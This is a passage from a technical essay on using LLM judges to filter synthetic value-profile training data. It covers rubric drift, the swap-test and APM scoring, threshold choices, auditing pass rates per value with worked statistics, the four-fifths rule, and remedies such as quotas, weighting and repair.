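In a pipeline for value profiles, a reviser might add checks such as "suggests a written agreement" or "presents both sides". The fitting answer to the loan question would fail both, even though they sound reasonable. Suppose an added check passes 95% of responses for people who put savings first and 70% of those for people who put family first. If it is independent of the other checks and a response must pass them all, it multiplies the ratio of the family-first pass rate to the savings-first pass rate by 0.74.

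Letting the model delete or merge checks, but not add them, prevented most of the drift. Asgari and colleagues also developed a way to test each change against labelled examples. When several checks fail the same output, they share the credit equally if the output was flawed, or the blame if it was correct. The system rejects any new check that receives blame and keeps any old check that was the only one to catch a flaw. It also protects checks written by people or learned from their labels. With these rules, 9 of 10 rubrics that had drifted stayed within five points of their original quality.

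### Declaring the weights

The simplest remedy for silent value completion is to state in the profile how the person settles conflicts between values. For example, the developer could add to the man's profile that "honesty comes first, but not at the expense of someone else's celebration". Because the person is invented, the developer can choose any ranking and vary it across the dataset, so that some people put honesty first and others put family peace first.

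Declared weights do not ensure that the judge scores each clause correctly. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave GPT-6.1-sol the rule against naming a winner in such cases. It still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores differed from the human ones.

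People differ in the same way. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in only 0.6% of cases when the researchers applied it to that person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but in 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other people. A profile may therefore need to describe what honesty means to the person as well as how much it matters to them.

Unlike a contest between two responses, a filter can keep both. If the profile does not rank honesty and family peace, a developer could accept any response that takes both seriously and reject any that ignores one. Pan and colleagues recommend leaving such cases undecided unless someone states the missing assumption. Keeping both responses in the training data also avoids teaching the model that one value always takes priority.

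### Using judges from several families

*CoEval* (2026) addresses self-preference by dropping any judge from the same family as the model it would score. This stops a judge from favouring its own family's responses directly, but the remaining judges can still share a preference for certain values.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion relative to those built on Llama, so a majority vote among a panel of all three could preserve that preference. Averaging their scores would reduce the influence of an extreme judge but would not remove a preference they all share. The similar group rankings that Elle found suggest that such shared preferences are common.

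Judges can also make the same mistakes. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the LLM judges and the decision models, with a correlation of 0.95. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between related models as independent verification. A panel is most useful when its members disagree, because these disagreements show a developer which responses people should read.

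### Subtracting the score for an opposing profile

The swap test, in which a judge scores a response against its real profile and then an opposite one, can also supply a score for filtering:

D = J(y, P) − J(y, P′)

Here J is the judge's score, y is the response, P is the profile the response was written for and P′ is the opposing profile. The subtraction removes any bonus that depends only on the response, such as extra points for good writing, because the bonus appears in both terms.

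Such bonuses can be large. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge's average rating for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. When the judge received a randomly chosen profile to compare with the response, the rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48, so giving the judge a profile reduces the bonus but doesn't remove it.

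The subtraction does not remove a bias that depends on the profile, and can make it worse. Suppose a good response deserves 4 against its own profile and 2 against the opposing one, but the judge adds 0.5 whenever the profile puts savings first. A savings-first response then gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, while an equally good family-first response gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The gap is one point, compared with half a point if the judge had scored each response only against its own profile.

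A high D can also come from exaggeration, so the rubric would still need an upper limit. "Give him the $8,000 and never ask for it back" is further from a savings-first profile than the fitting answer is, so it might get a higher D.

Before using this method, a developer can check whether the judge gives opposite scores to opposite descriptions. Spohn and colleagues had candidate judges score how well each response followed a style, such as "persuasive", and then how well it avoided that style. On their scale from 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11. A judge that gives 8 for both is probably scoring something else, such as general quality.

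### What the APM theorem guarantees

Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) is a benchmark that avoids judge bias by assigning preferences to user traits at random. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the reverse in another. A model can't succeed by relying on stereotypes, because the connection between traits and preferences has no meaning outside the run.

The benchmark describes user u by a list of traits, aᵤ, and uses a random table of numbers, C, to turn the traits into preferences, pᵤ = Caᵤ. The reward for a response y is

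r = Σⱼ pᵤⱼ Jⱼ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's score for how strongly the response shows style j, and pᵤⱼ is how much the user wants that style, with a negative number meaning that the user wants to avoid it.

Spohn and colleagues proved that a model that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero, whatever biases the judge has. The proof assumes that every entry of C averages zero and that C is independent of the user's traits, the request and the response. Each term in the expected reward is then the average of an entry of C multiplied by an average that contains the judge's score. The first average is zero, so every term is zero.

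This does not make individual decisions fair. Suppose half the users want gentle answers (+1) and half want to avoid them (−1). A model gives everyone the same answer, which deserves a gentleness score of 5, but the judge gives it 8. The reward is then 8 for the first half and −8 for the second, so the judge's 3-point error raises the reward for the first half and lowers it for the second. These effects cancel, and the average reward is zero, as the theorem predicts. But a filter that kept only positive rewards would keep every answer for the users who want gentleness and none for the others.

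Value profiles also violate the theorem's assumptions. A developer can randomly decide that enthusiastic users like persuasive answers, but cannot randomly decide that someone who puts family first wants advice that puts savings first. The theorem covers only models whose responses do not depend on the user, whereas responses in a profile dataset are supposed to depend on the profile. If a judge recognises gentleness more readily than bluntness, it can underrate every response written for people who want bluntness, and the theorem does not rule this out.

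## Setting thresholds and checking what was removed

After choosing a judge and writing a rubric, a developer still has to decide how high a profile or response must score to be kept. Developers have set this threshold in very different ways, and only some trained a model on unfiltered data to see whether the filter helped.

### Thresholds in use

*FineInstructions* has one of the better-tested thresholds. It kept question-and-answer pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5, then trained small models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections. Within each collection, both models trained on the same amount of text.

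| Test | Smaller collection: unfiltered | Smaller collection: filtered | Larger collection: unfiltered | Larger collection: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with reference answers | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Harder questions of the same kind | 20.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Open-ended requests, scored out of 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

When a judge compared the two models' answers directly, the filtered model won 61.4% of the time for the larger collection but only 46.5% for the smaller one. For the smaller collection, the filtered model still beat models trained by other methods more often than the unfiltered model did. The filter seems to have helped with open-ended requests and made no consistent difference to factual accuracy.

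In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) set a higher threshold for a family of Japanese and English models. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote responses and then scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The developers kept only responses that scored 5 on all five criteria. After this filter and two others, 71% to 91% of the prompts in one large set of standard language tasks still had a response, depending on how much reasoning the model did before answering. The model evidently gave full marks freely, perhaps partly because it was scoring its own responses. The score a developer requires is therefore a poor guide to how strict a filter is. The paper's description of this filter includes no comparison with a looser one.

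A third team, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), found that thresholds generally didn't help. For *FineVision*, they collected 24 million examples for training models that read images and text. Judges scored each question and answer on formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and how well the image suited the question. The team then trained small models on data that met various thresholds. Filtering on a single score generally brought no improvement, and the full dataset still gave the best results when they required a minimum on all four scores.

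One likely reason is that a low score often reflected the type of task rather than a fault. Mathematics examples scored lower on all four measures, so a combined threshold would have removed many of them. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own scores and note that other teams have gained from more targeted selection. They also cite Pouget and colleagues (2024), who found that keeping only English captions improved results on Western-centred tests but made the model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

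These three datasets show that a sensible-looking threshold can fail to improve a model, and that whether it helps can depend on the test. For a value dataset, that is a reason to report results separately for each value, since an average could rise while the model got worse at serving people with uncommon values. None of the three was built around value profiles, so they can't show which adherence score to require or whose values a threshold would remove.

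### Two judges that agree

Developers often defend a judge by showing that a second judge agrees with it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for AI agents that delegate work to other agents. GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 records and judged them, passing 2,871 (65%). The developers drew 100 records at random from the full set, including ones the judge had rejected, and gave them to GPT-6 Sol with the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91%.

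With 100 records, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. How far 91% is above chance depends on the pass rate. Two judges that each passed 65% of records at random would agree about 55% of the time, so 91% is well above chance. But if each passed 95% at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, so 91% agreement would be barely above chance for a profile filter that rejects very little.

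The overall rate also doesn't show where the disagreements are. If 20 of the 100 records concerned people who put family duty first, and all nine disagreements fell among them, the judges would agree on only 55% of those records and on all of the others. Judges can also agree because they share a bias, even when they come from different companies.

The developers also show that the records they kept cover several fields, including software engineering, data analysis and security. They don't give the mix of fields before filtering, so readers can't calculate any field's pass rate.

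### Auditing a filter

No profile dataset is known to come with pass rates for each value, either. PersonaFactory reports pass rates for each generator, but developers who want them for each value have to measure them themselves.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 profiles, each with one response. The person puts personal choice first in 8,000 of the profiles and family duty first in the other 2,000. A plausibility check and an adherence judge filter the pool, with the same error rates as in the earlier worked example. The developer doesn't know those rates and has to estimate them.

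The audit starts before filtering, with a label for the values in each profile. If the developer specified the values when generating the profile, the labels already exist. Otherwise a person or a model, preferably not the model that will judge the profiles, has to read and label them. Recording the topic of each request and the generator also helps. If one generator wrote most of the duty-first responses and the judge gave its style low scores, the result would look like a bias against duty.

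Filtering also requires a complete log of rejected items. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), writes every rejected item to a file with the stage and reason for rejection, and reports pass rates for each stage. Its developers treat an item that disappears without a reason as a bug.

A log like this records only the first check that an item fails. In a companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), the same team found that a check for invented facts and a check for general quality rejected largely different items. To see what each check would reject by itself, a developer can run every check on every item in a random sample of the original pool.

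The log also needs the number of items that entered each stage. LLM-jp-4 includes a set of 1,462 safety-related prompts, for which Liu and colleagues list 202, 1,230 and 30 remaining examples at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These counts add up to 1,462, so the filters probably kept every prompt once and rejected none. Without the number that entered at each effort level, a reader could mistake the counts for pass rates of 14%, 84% and 2%.

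For the pool of 10,000, the log and a human review might give these results:

| | Choice first | Duty first |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles generated | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Passed the plausibility check | 7,840 | 1,700 |
| Responses that then passed the adherence judge | 6,860 | 1,224 |
| Overall pass rate, with 95% confidence interval | 85.8% (85.0–86.5%) | 61.2% (59.1–63.3%) |
| Rejected responses that reviewers found good | 36 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
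| Accepted responses that reviewers found good | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Estimated share of good responses that the judge rejected | 5% | 15% |

The pass-rate ratio is 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.74, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. If 28 of 40 profiles of committed pacifists passed, their ratio to the choice-first group would be 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00. The filter might be passing them at two-thirds of the choice-first group's rate or at the same rate. With 400 such profiles and the same pass rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.87.

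A gap can look more certain than it is for two reasons. A developer who tests 40 values at the 95% level should expect about two false alarms even if the filter treats all values alike. If many responses share a profile or a request, they are not independent, so the intervals should be wider than these formulas give.

### Finding the judge's mistakes

Pass rates can't show whether the judge was right, so people have to read some of the responses. In the example, they read 100 rejected and 100 accepted responses for each value, mixed together, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Ideally, some reviewers hold the value themselves, since outsiders may share the judge's assumptions about people who do.

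A developer who had reviewed only the rejected responses would have found that 36% of them were good in one group and 43% in the other, which looks like a small difference. But the judge rejected a larger share of the duty-first responses to begin with. The more useful figure is the share of all good responses that it rejected:

R·h / (R·h + K·k)

Here R and K are the numbers of responses the judge rejected and kept, and h and k are the shares of each that reviewers found good. For the duty-first group, R is 476 and K is 1,224, so the estimated share of good responses that the judge rejected is (476 × 0.43) / (476 × 0.43 + 1,224 × 0.94), or about 15%. For the choice-first group it is 5%. The judge was three times as likely to reject a good response if it was written for someone who put duty first. These estimates are rough (about 12–18% and 4–6%) because reviewers checked only 100 rejected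 responses per group, but the ranges don't overlap.

Planting errors is an easier way to find the opposite mistake, accepting bad responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues inserted faulty items into their data so they knew in advance which ones a check should reject. For a profile dataset, a developer could use the swap test, pairing 100 profiles from each group with responses written for the opposing value and counting how many the judge accepts. A judge could reject most of these obvious mismatches and still accept generic responses.

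### Training with and without the filter

Filtering with an accurate judge might still not improve the trained model. The only way to find out is to train otherwise identical models with and without the filter. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) trained a small language model using a pipeline that kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 candidate records in one stage. Li lists the reasons for rejection, such as repeated lines and low quality scores, but doesn't credit any filter with an improvement because Li did no matched run without it.

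One unfiltered run isn't quite enough, because a filter changes the amount of data, its quality and the mix of values all at once. Four training sets can separate these effects:

- all 10,000 examples
- the 8,084 that passed
- 8,084 chosen at random from the full pool
- the 8,084 that passed, with weights that restore the original 80:20 mix

If the second model does better than the third, the filter worked better than random selection. If the fourth serves duty-first users better than the second, the changed mix was harmful. *From Procedures to Permissions* includes a comparison like the first, and random selection gave consistently worse results than the judge's selection. This result is much stronger evidence for the paper's filter than the 91% agreement.

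Each model should answer new requests from both groups, and a different judge from the one used for filtering should score the answers. Results also vary between training runs, so confirming a small difference requires repeated runs. Repeating runs takes far less compute for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, but four training sets with three runs each still means training twelve models.

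### The four-fifths rule

A developer could investigate any pass-rate ratio below 0.8, a threshold borrowed from US employment practice. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.7 and the hiring test would need a closer look.

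The rule prompted investigation but didn't settle a case. An employer could defend a test by showing that it measured something the job required. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps could also matter if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger ones might not if they were based on small numbers.

In the audit example, the overall ratio of 0.71 is below the four-fifths threshold, but each stage passes on its own, with a ratio of 0.87 for the plausibility check and 0.82 for the adherence judge. The shortfall appears only when the two ratios are multiplied, so a developer who uses the rule should apply it to the whole pipeline.

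The ratio of each group's pass rate to the highest one can also miss large differences when most items pass. If a filter keeps 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82, but the filter rejects the second group ten times as often. With dozens of values, a tiny group may have the highest pass rate by chance, which makes every other value look bad. The average pass rate is a steadier baseline.

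A more basic limit is that synthetic profiles, unlike job applicants, have no claim to fair treatment. Filtering affects the future users who hold the value, and a ratio of 0.8 has no known relationship to how well a model will serve them. Four-fifths is a convenient threshold at which to start reading rejected items, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better than 0.75 or 0.9.

### When several responses are acceptable

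Reasonable people may disagree about whether a response is good or bad, and the human review doesn't allow for this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such disagreement when developers turn human feedback into training data. They gave 20 Malaysian participants questions about local life, each with three responses. For each question, three participants marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

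For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A system that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other acceptable ones. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79% figure shows that participants found most responses acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded responses reflected a coherent point of view, though Chua and colleagues don't claim that all of them did.

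Choosing one winner also distorted the ranking. The third response won only 14 of the 107 questions, but a majority accepted it for 73. The first won 57 and the second 36, although the second had slightly more acceptances in total (220 to 212). Tie-breaking may explain part of that.

A filter can avoid this by keeping every acceptable response, but the problem returns when a developer pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. For LLM-jp-4, a judge scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. On most prompts, the pipeline preferred the highest-scoring response and rejected the lowest if the highest scored above 6 and the gap was at least two points. A response that scored 8 could therefore be rejected in favour of a 10. CuratorKIT drops a pair if the rejected response also clears the quality threshold. Its developers justify the rule by saying that such pairs teach the model little,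 but it also prevents training from penalising an acceptable answer.

In an audit, the equivalent precaution is to save each reviewer's verdict, not just the majority's. Auditors can then see whether the reviewers who hold a value accepted a response that the others rejected, before counting it as a correct rejection.

### Remedies and what they cost

Once an audit has found a gap, a developer could give each group its own threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, one group scored 0.3 lower on average, so a threshold of 0.7 for that group and 1 for the other would equalise the pass rates. This discards no additional data and is the right correction if the judge scored that group's responses unfairly low. If the responses really were worse, the lower threshold lets in more bad ones. Separate thresholds also require fine-grained scores. On a five-point scale, the smallest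 reduction from a threshold of 4 is to 3, which may be far too much. Most profiles also combine several values, so it may be unclear which threshold applies.

A quota sets the final mix directly. CuratorKIT can reduce overrepresented categories to a target share, and it warns the developer when a category falls short. In the audit example, restoring the 80:20 mix this way would mean discarding 1,964 of the 6,860 choice-first responses that passed, leaving 4,896. The developer could instead generate about 800 more duty-first profiles, of which about 490 should pass. With either method, the judge still determines which duty-first responses remain. If it rejects those that advise real sacrifice, the dataset will lack such responses even if the mix is 80:20.

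Weighting can restore the original mix without discarding more examples. After filtering, each duty-first example could count 1.4 times as much as a choice-first one. Developers already weight examples for other purposes. Liu and colleagues repeated their safety-related examples 16 times and trained for two passes through the data, so the model saw each of those examples 32 times. Heavy repetition may cause a model to memorise a few examples instead of learning the general pattern. A gentler option is to skip the threshold and weight every response by its score, so that borderline responses count for less but aren't lost. A biased judge would still shift the mix, though usually by less, and some bad responses would stay in.

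The developer can also repair failures instead of deleting them. When an answer in CuratorKIT strays from its source text, the software makes up to five attempts to fix it, for example by making the generator less random, giving it stricter instructions or rewriting the question. If an answer fails on quality, the generator receives the criterion on which it scored lowest, along with the judge's comment, and rewrites the answer once. The companion study found that diagnosing and repairing failures this way recovered more items than generating again. The tests used answers based on documents, so a profile pipeline would need its own repairs, with the profile in place of the source text.

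Repair is particularly risky for values because the rewritten response has to satisfy the same judge. For example, the judge might reject "let the money go and keep your brother" for failing to mention a written agreement, and the generator would then add one to pass. The pass rate for family-first responses would rise, but the advice would have moved towards what the judge would tell anyone, whatever their values. Reviewers should therefore compare a sample of responses before and after repair. Repair adds a modest number of calls at this scale, since 1,456 adherence failures at five calls each come to at most 7,280, plus the judging.

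A better generator may help more than any of these. In the companion study, generator size had the largest effect on the quality of the trained models, followed by filtering and repair.

### Should pass rates be equal?

Equalizing pass rates between groups can make the data worse. In the example, 87.5% of choice-first responses passed the adherence judge. To reach the same rate, the duty-first group would need about 264 more acceptances, but the judge had wrongly rejected only about 204 good responses. Even a perfect selection would include some 60 bad ones. If the developer chose the 264 at random from the rejected responses, about 150 of them would be bad, and the share of bad responses in the group's kept data would rise from 6% to 15%. The model would then learn to serve these users badly.

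A more defensible aim is for the judge to accept good responses at the same rate whatever value they express. That would raise the acceptance rate for good duty-first responses from 85% to 95%, adding about 136 good responses and no bad ones. The rest of the gap comes from the generator, so closing it requires better responses.

Some values should have a low pass rate because the developer doesn't want them in the dataset. Few developers would train a model to give sympathetic advice to someone whose profile includes calls for violence against an ethnic group. A pass rate near zero for such profiles means the filter is working.

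Such exclusions can be hard to tell apart from a judge's dislikes. If a rubric asks only for "appropriate" responses, a judge might reject the violent profile along with one that opposes divorce on religious grounds, and the log would show the same reason for both. To avoid this, a written rule should state what the developer excludes and why, with examples on both sides of the line, and it should be applied in a separate stage with its own log entry. LLM-jp-4 uses a separate stage for a less sensitive exclusion, removing questions about the model itself because the developers wrote dedicated examples for those.

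With such a rule, a developer can leave the excluded profiles out of the pass-rate ratio and have people read a sample of them. If the profile that opposes divorce is in that sample, either the judge has misapplied the rule or the rule is broader than the developer intended.
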